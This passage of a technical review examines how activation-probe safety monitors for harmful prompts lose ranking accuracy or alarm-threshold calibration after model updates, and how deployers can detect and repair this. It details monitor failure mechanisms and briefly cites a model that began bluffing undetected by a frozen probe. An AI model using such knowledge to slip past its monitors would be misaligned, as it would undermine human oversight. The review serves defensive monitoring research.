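Before the update, both harmful prompts score above both harmless ones, so the AUROC is 1. After the rotation, the old probe scores harmful prompt A below harmless prompt D. Three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

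A linear map can undo the rotation:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & 0.50 \\ -0.50 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A researcher can find this map from the activations of two of the prompts in both models, without knowing which prompts are harmful. Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restores the original scores.

If the update instead erased the harmfulness coordinate by setting it to zero, A and C would both move to (0, 3), and no map or retrained probe could separate them.

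Duan ran both kinds of test. In 42 cells, new probes trained on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan then fitted such a map for each model, update and layer, again from unlabeled prompts. Of 216 cells, 105 didn't need repair, and the maps repaired the other 111. Probes for private data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC. With the maps, they scored 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes also returned to their original level. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the scores much worse, so an arbitrary map isn't enough.

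The averages are better evidence than the perfect repair rate, because Duan's standard for a repair was low. Duan counted a map as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70. A harmfulness probe that started at 0.95 could pass the 0.70 threshold and still be much worse than before.

The results make it unlikely that the signal was erased in these cells, but they don't show that the model still uses it. A flexible map may also rebuild the old harmfulness score from other information that accompanies harm, such as particular words. Realignment also requires the developer to have either the old model or its saved activations for the prompts used to fit the map.

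Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, so they don't need to fit a map. A rotation changes every activation but not the angles between them, so in the example above a probe that used only these angles would be unaffected. They compute the angles from the activations of all layers together. Probes that use these angles held up better than ordinary ones after both quantization and fine-tuning. They can also work on an unrelated model, whereas ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, although the two models have the same width and depth.

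Anchors can fail too. A probe that predicts whether a solution to a math problem will be correct scored only 0.52 when Bakker and Louizos transferred it to GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model scored about 0.79, so the model's activations contained the information, but the transferred probe failed to extract it.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tested whether a developer could predict which probes an update would damage. The predictors used information available before testing the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the old activations. The baseline was a lookup table of average losses in similar cells. The figures below are rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 means the predicted order was perfect.

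| What the predictor had not seen in training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The particular update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| The monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| The model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan set the threshold for success in advance at an improvement of 0.05. The predictor met it for new updates and monitors but not for a new model, perhaps because the benchmark had only two models. Checking the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler ways of choosing cells. That could help a developer with hundreds of probes, but someone with only a few can more reliably measure the probes' AUROC on the new model.

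### Base-model probes after instruction tuning and distillation

Larger changes to a model don't necessarily damage a probe more. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained XSTest probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to an instruct model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from the same base. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, which here means SFT on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

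The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. On a second set of prompts, which the probes hadn't seen in training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. None of the eight comparisons on either set shows a big drop, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of about 0.045 in one of the distilled models.

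In a simple model where the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation, which explains why a rotation can do so little harm. At 30° the share is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles.

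A 30° rotation was much more harmful in the four-prompt example because the prompts varied widely along the second coordinate. If the second coordinates were ±0.3 instead of ±3, all four pairs would stay in the right order. Tsatsos suggests that part of the real rotation was into directions the probe ignores. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

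Some of the transfer may also be easy because a prompt's wording stays the same when the model changes. A text-only classifier scored 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.64 on the second set, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models. To the extent that a probe responds to alarming words, its success after an update doesn't show that the model has kept a deeper representation of harm.

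### Why the studies disagree

Shire and Kim also found little loss of AUROC across 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. In their 18 main comparisons, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, although false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold sometimes changed a lot. In nine LoRA runs on Mistral-7B, the median AUROC loss was about 0.009, a quarter of what Duan found. They conclude that differences in the model, data, task or amount of training could explain the gap.

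Shire and Kim report results for the layer they had selected for each probe, while Duan counted six fixed layers equally. Some of the failures in Duan's benchmark may therefore be at layers a developer wouldn't use.

The choice of token also differs. Duan's probes read the final token of a prompt in chat format, whereas Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that this choice can matter a great deal. Laubrock gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts, followed by a question about whether a human or an AI had written them. When probes trained on one version were applied to the other, they lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average if they read the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, the average loss rose to between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers. For comparison, a fall in $d'$ from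 3 to 2 lowers AUROC from 0.98 to 0.92.

Many of the text-token probes were at their maximum score, which could hide a loss, but the losses were also small on short chat messages, where the scores had room to fall. When Shire and Kim read the last token of the chat template instead, one update lowered AUROC by up to 0.048, though they also reselected the layer for that test. This pattern makes sense because the model produces its answer from the last token, and post-training changes how it answers.

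Duan found that probes reading the model's responses lost more than those reading prompts (0.082 against 0.030 in a test of 12 cells). A developer who wants a probe to last might therefore have it read the tokens of the user's request, though that would suit a probe for harmful requests better than one for the model's own behavior.

### Which training stage does the most damage

Shire and Kim describe an anonymous 2026 submission, *Fighting the drift*, which followed probes through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between a frozen probe and a retrained one appeared after SFT. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap, but in some cases it did worse than the frozen probe. Duan's perfect repair rate may therefore not hold for full post-training, which changes a model more than a small adapter does.

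Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found the same pattern for directions that separate tests from ordinary use. They computed a new direction at each stage of OLMo-3's training. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the later ones in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. After SFT, the directions at different stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, but steering with them had a larger effect at each successive stage.

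The smaller weight changes in reinforcement learning may explain why it does less damage to probes. Tsatsos excluded models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations were too similar to the base models' (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998) to test transfer. The model's behavior can still change, however. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models with RLVR and used a frozen probe to distinguish problems with a derivable answer from those without one. Even in runs where the model's honesty collapsed, the probe's AUROC was about 0.90 to 0.99. The probe could still rank the two kinds of problem, but its AUROC was of little use for detecting that the model had begun to bluff.

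Retraining a probe at each stage can show whether the signal itself has become weaker. The results depend on the property:

- *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that retrained truth probes made fewer errors after post-training than before it in OLMo-3 7B and 32B, however many labels they had.
- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could recover information from earlier in the prompt in OLMo-2-7B. Their accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then stayed about the same.
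- Laubrock found that retrained probes for authorship at the last token did worse after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts.

The first two results are strong evidence against general erasure. They also show that a frozen probe can miss an improvement, because its AUROC may stay the same while a retrained probe's rises. But Laubrock's result suggests that some information becomes harder to read at the point where the model answers.

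Probes trained on the base model may last longer than those trained at later stages. *The base case* (2026), another anonymous submission described by Shire and Kim, gives this conclusion in its title. It transferred safety probes between checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. The probes' rankings generally survived, so base-model probes may last longer mainly because their thresholds hold better. Even if a base-model probe lasts well, it may not be the most accurate choice for a given release. In Tsatsos's eight comparisons, a probe trained on the newer model had an AUROC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred one.

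### What this implies for neuron monitors

All of these probes can use every coordinate of the activations they read, so the results are only indirect evidence about monitors built on a few neurons. If an update moves part of a signal to other neurons, a monitor that reads thirty neurons can lose that part completely, while a dense probe may already give those other neurons some weight. However, fine-tuning usually changes each neuron's weights only slightly, and the hallucination classifiers that Gao and colleagues moved from chat models to base models kept some of their accuracy.

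A sparse monitor would also no longer be sparse after realignment. The probe in the four-prompt example originally used only the first coordinate, but combined with the map, it uses both new coordinates, with weights of 0.87 and 0.50. Similarly, a map fitted over all the neurons in a layer could restore the scores of a thirty-neuron monitor, but the repaired monitor might depend on thousands of neurons.

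A direct test could use Duan's design. Researchers would train classifiers on a few selected neurons, on equally many random neurons and on the whole layer, then freeze all three and apply the same updates to the model. Including full fine-tuning and larger models would also help, since Duan tested only LoRA-based training on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. If the classifier on the selected neurons lost much more accuracy than the one on the whole layer, retraining a sparse probe over the whole layer would show whether the signal had moved to other neurons.

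## Alarm thresholds after a model update

A model update can make a monitor's alarm threshold badly wrong while barely changing how well the monitor ranks prompts. In the 16 public updates that Shire and Kim tested, AUROC hardly moved, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts above the old threshold rose from 1% to 15%. A developer can usually correct this without new labels by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, but AUROC won't show that a reset is needed.

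### How a monitor can fail with its ranking intact

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores on harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows how these rates change if an update adds the same amount to every score and the threshold stays at 2.33.

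| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| +1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

As in the example of neuron 507, AUROC stays the same because every score moves by the same amount, but the operating point (the false-positive and true-positive rates at the chosen threshold) changes. After an upward shift, the monitor raises too many alarms, which its operators will probably notice. After a downward shift, it raises fewer alarms and misses more harmful prompts, 63% of them in the last row, and operators may mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

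Gao and colleagues reported AUROC when they moved hallucination classifiers from chat models to base models, so their results don't show whether an alarm threshold would have transferred too.

### Probes in products

Google DeepMind uses activation probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes performed about as well as a separate Gemini model prompted to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

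When a probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can interrupt the response. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data by minimizing a weighted sum of errors that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also tested a version with two thresholds, which calls a language model only when the probe's score falls between them. If an update moved the scores, the system could start calling the language model far more often, or stop calling it for requests that needed further checking.

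They studied changes in the prompts, such as much longer inputs, not changes in the model. Shire and Kim also assume, but don't show, that a deployer would keep an old threshold after an update. It is therefore unknown whether any product has failed this way.

### Sixteen updates at a 1% target

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using activations averaged over tokens. They set each threshold to flag at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with its updated version and kept everything else, including the probe's layer and the averages used to standardize its inputs. They tested 16 updates, two of them on both Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix prompts, which gives 18 combinations of update and prompt set.

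In the first phase, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cells. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. The table shows 11 of the 18 cells, and its top five rows are from the first phase.

| Update | Prompts | False-alarm rate after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged (%) | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1 | −0.006 |
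| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3 → 89.4 | −0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3 → 68.1 | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0 → 57.0 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 37.1 → 42.7 | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0 → 89.8 | +0.003 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 82.9 → 83.7 | 0.000 |
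| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 1.06 | 83.1 → 83.5 | 0.000 |
| Tülu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.78 | 82.5 → 77.8 | −0.001 |
| Tülu-3-8B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.91 | 82.8 → 81.4 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8 → 36.5 | −0.004 |

The largest increase in the false-alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. AUROC changed so little that no drop in the 18 cells would count as big under Duan's standard.

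Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the worst-case rates, the monitor would raise about 10,100 false alarms a day before the update and catch 396 harmful prompts. After the update, it would raise about 151,000 false alarms and catch 791. The share of alarms that were real would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%, so reviewers would find the monitor much less useful even though it caught about twice as many harmful prompts.

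The update to Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 had the opposite effect, and the monitor caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. This is the only case in which the monitor raised fewer alarms after an update, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. The release also changed the model's settings for token positions and long-range attention, so the cause may not be the new weights alone.

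The increase is less certain in four of the ten cells where the rate at least doubled on average, because the range across random splits included ratios below 2. A 1% threshold is hard to set precisely because, with 1,000 harmless prompts, it depends on roughly the ten that score highest.

General measures of similarity between models wouldn't have revealed the problem. The false-alarm rate tripled between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, even though a standard measure of how similarly two models arrange the same prompts (1 means identically) was at least 0.993 at every layer.

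### Why the phases aren't comparable

Several things changed at once between the two phases, so the design can't establish that the move from a base model to an instruct model breaks thresholds and that later updates mostly don't. Every update in the first phase started from a base model, and Shire and Kim gave the models before and after the update the prompt as plain text. In the second phase, they gave instruct models the prompt in chat format and read only the user's tokens. They used mainly Aegis prompts in the first phase and only WildGuardMix prompts in the second. They chose the second phase's updates by a rule they had fixed in advance, but no record of such a rule survives for the first.

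The choice of tokens probably matters too. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 Instruct had doubled the false-alarm rate, but it cut the rate by at least half in the test that used the last token of the chat format and a newly selected layer.

In the second phase, the steps after SFT had little effect, with ratios from 0.78 to 1.06. According to Shire and Kim's summary, *The base case* also found that thresholds moved less when the starting model had already been post-trained. These results, and the earlier evidence that SFT causes most of the damage to probes, make it plausible that SFT is also the riskiest stage for thresholds.

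The content of the training data may matter as much as the training stage. Shire and Kim fine-tuned base Mistral-7B with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data. After only 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the probe's harmful side. Each result comes from a single training run, but making a model safer could plausibly cause many false alarms.

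### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A probe's false-alarm rate can be much higher on particular kinds of prompt than it is on average. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, a probe at layer 16 flagged 48% of the safe but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, up from 5%.

Tsatsos found a similar increase with another set of prompts. At their default threshold, probes on four base models flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled versions of those models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of those harmful-sounding requests, even though they kept nearly all of their AUROC.

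### Looser thresholds

A threshold with a higher target false-alarm rate looks more stable when the change is measured as a ratio. At a 5% target, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cells, compared with ten at the lower target. The same Mistral update still reduced it by more than half.

The shape of the normal curve explains part of this. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.5 raises a 1% false-alarm rate to 3.4%, more than three times its target. The threshold for a 5% rate is 1.64, and the same shift raises that rate to 12.6%, two and a half times its target. The looser threshold adds 7.6 percentage points and the stricter one adds 2.4, so a looser threshold can add more false alarms even when its rate rises by a smaller factor.

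*The base case* also found that thresholds drifted at a 5% target, although it used different models, so its drift figures aren't directly comparable.

### The mean and spread of harmless scores

Most of the change in false alarms comes from two properties of the harmless scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Shire and Kim tested this by taking each harmless prompt's old score $x$ and calculating

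$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the old mean and standard deviation and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the new ones. This moves and stretches the old distribution without otherwise changing its shape. They then counted how many of these adjusted scores reached the old threshold.

Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. A prompt that used to score 2 would now score 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.5, which is above the alarm threshold of 2.33. The higher mean alone would increase the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.4%, the larger standard deviation alone would increase it to 6%, and both together would increase it to about 11%.

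The second phase had 63 combinations of update and layer. The calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of them, or 73% when it used only the change in mean. Shire and Kim registered their predictions before they had any scores, which makes the result more convincing. However, the false-alarm rate barely changed in most combinations, so a good fit was easy to get. In the 22 where it did change, the calculation was close in 17, but in only nine when it used only the change in mean.

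The account can explain a change only after it has happened, because it requires scores from the updated model. It also doesn't explain why training changed the scores.

### A check without labels

The same idea gives a check that a deployer can run with stored harmless prompts. If $T$ is the threshold and the scores are roughly normal, the estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

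where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, $G$ is about 11.

Shire and Kim compared this check with simpler ones on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. They calculated $G$ from one set of harmless prompts and measured the real false-alarm rate on another.

| Check | Bad thresholds detected | Good thresholds cleared |
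|---|---|---|
| AUROC, using Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of alarms on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The formula did no better overall than counting how many stored prompts now set off the alarm, so most deployers may as well use the count. The general test flagged nearly half of the thresholds that were still good, because scores can change noticeably without affecting the top 1%.

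Neither of the two better methods is exact. At a true rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 prompts produces ten alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about three. A set of 5,000 produces 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. Storing more prompts therefore makes it much easier to tell a real doubling in the alarm rate from noise.

### Resetting the threshold

The deployer can repair the monitor without changing the probe or labeling anything. They run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. If every score has risen by 1.3, the threshold moves from 2.33 to 3.63. In the nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold this way returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

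Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. The probe flagged 40% of harmful Aegis prompts before the Mistral base-to-instruct update. After the update, it flagged 79% with the old threshold and 35% with the reset one. The increase to 79% occurred because the old threshold was too low for the new scores. In the other first-phase updates, detection after the reset stayed close to its original level or rose.

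The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the deployer used to set the original threshold. In *The base case*, resetting thresholds by matching the old monitor's decisions on harmless inputs restored the false-alarm rate only when the inputs came from the same population.

Using unlabeled live traffic to set the new threshold is risky. One method chooses the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. If the monitor flagged 1.4% of traffic when 1% was harmful, it will still flag 1.4% when 5% is harmful. Harmful prompts then take up most of that 1.4%, which pushes the threshold too high. When Shire and Kim simulated this increase with Aegis prompts, the monitor caught only 21–23% of harmful prompts.

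They also recalculated the averages that standardize the probe's inputs, using a sample of traffic that was 99% harmless, but the false-alarm rate was still 5 to 24 times its target. The original averages came from a set of prompts that was half harmful, so centering the inputs on mostly harmless prompts makes ordinary requests look more harmful to the probe than they are.

### Why realignment may not fix the alarm rate

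Duan found that realignment, which maps the new model's activations back toward the old model's, can restore a lost ranking. Realignment is less reliable for thresholds. Shire and Kim kept the old threshold and tried realignment on both phases and on nine fine-tuning runs. The false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when the map was fitted by penalized regression, and in 13 when it was limited to rotations and reflections.

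AUROC was acceptable in every case, but it had been before realignment too. A map that fits activations well on average can still misplace the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Regression also tends to pull its predictions toward the average. A 20% reduction in the spread of harmless scores would lower a 1% false-alarm rate to about 0.2% without changing the ranking. This shrinkage may be only part of the reason, since Shire and Kim's early prediction of how much each map would shrink the scores was wrong.

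### Recalibrating or retraining

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, recommend recalibrating or adapting probes after model updates and retraining them after fine-tuning. Their probes detect attempts to obtain private information from an AI agent. When they moved probes from base Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version, accuracy fell at most layers, although probes at several later layers still worked well.

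Accuracy depends on both the ranking and the threshold, so this result doesn't show which one failed. For the same update, Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe had a slightly higher AUROC than before, and its false-alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.6, the smallest increase in the first phase. The two studies used different properties, prompts and tokens, so both results could be right. A new threshold is enough if the ranking is intact, but otherwise no threshold can restore the original performance, and the probe needs retraining or realignment.

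Das and Fioretto favor retraining the probe because it takes little compute. Retraining still requires labeled examples that suit the new model, and the new probe needs its own threshold.

### What to check after an update

A deployer would have to prepare before the update by keeping the harmless prompts that set the threshold, preferably several thousand, and some labeled harmful ones. Saved scores aren't enough, because the new model has to process the prompts again. The checks could then run in this order:

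1. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new model, in the format that users' requests will have, and count the alarms at the old threshold. This check found 94% of the bad thresholds in the first phase, while the AUROC criteria found 2%.
2. Measure AUROC with the labeled prompts. If it has fallen substantially, retrain or realign the probe before adjusting the threshold, because a reset can't repair the ranking.
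3. Reset the threshold if the false-alarm rate has moved or the probe has changed. Realigned probes need this step too, since their false-alarm rates were often wrong at the old threshold.
4. Measure how many harmful prompts the monitor catches at the new threshold. In the Mistral example, detection was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.
5. Test harmless prompts that sound dangerous as a separate group, because their false-alarm rate can approach 50% after an update.
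6. Review a sample of recent harmless traffic. If its false-alarm rate differs from that of the stored prompts, the stored set no longer represents what users ask, and the deployer needs a new one to set the threshold.
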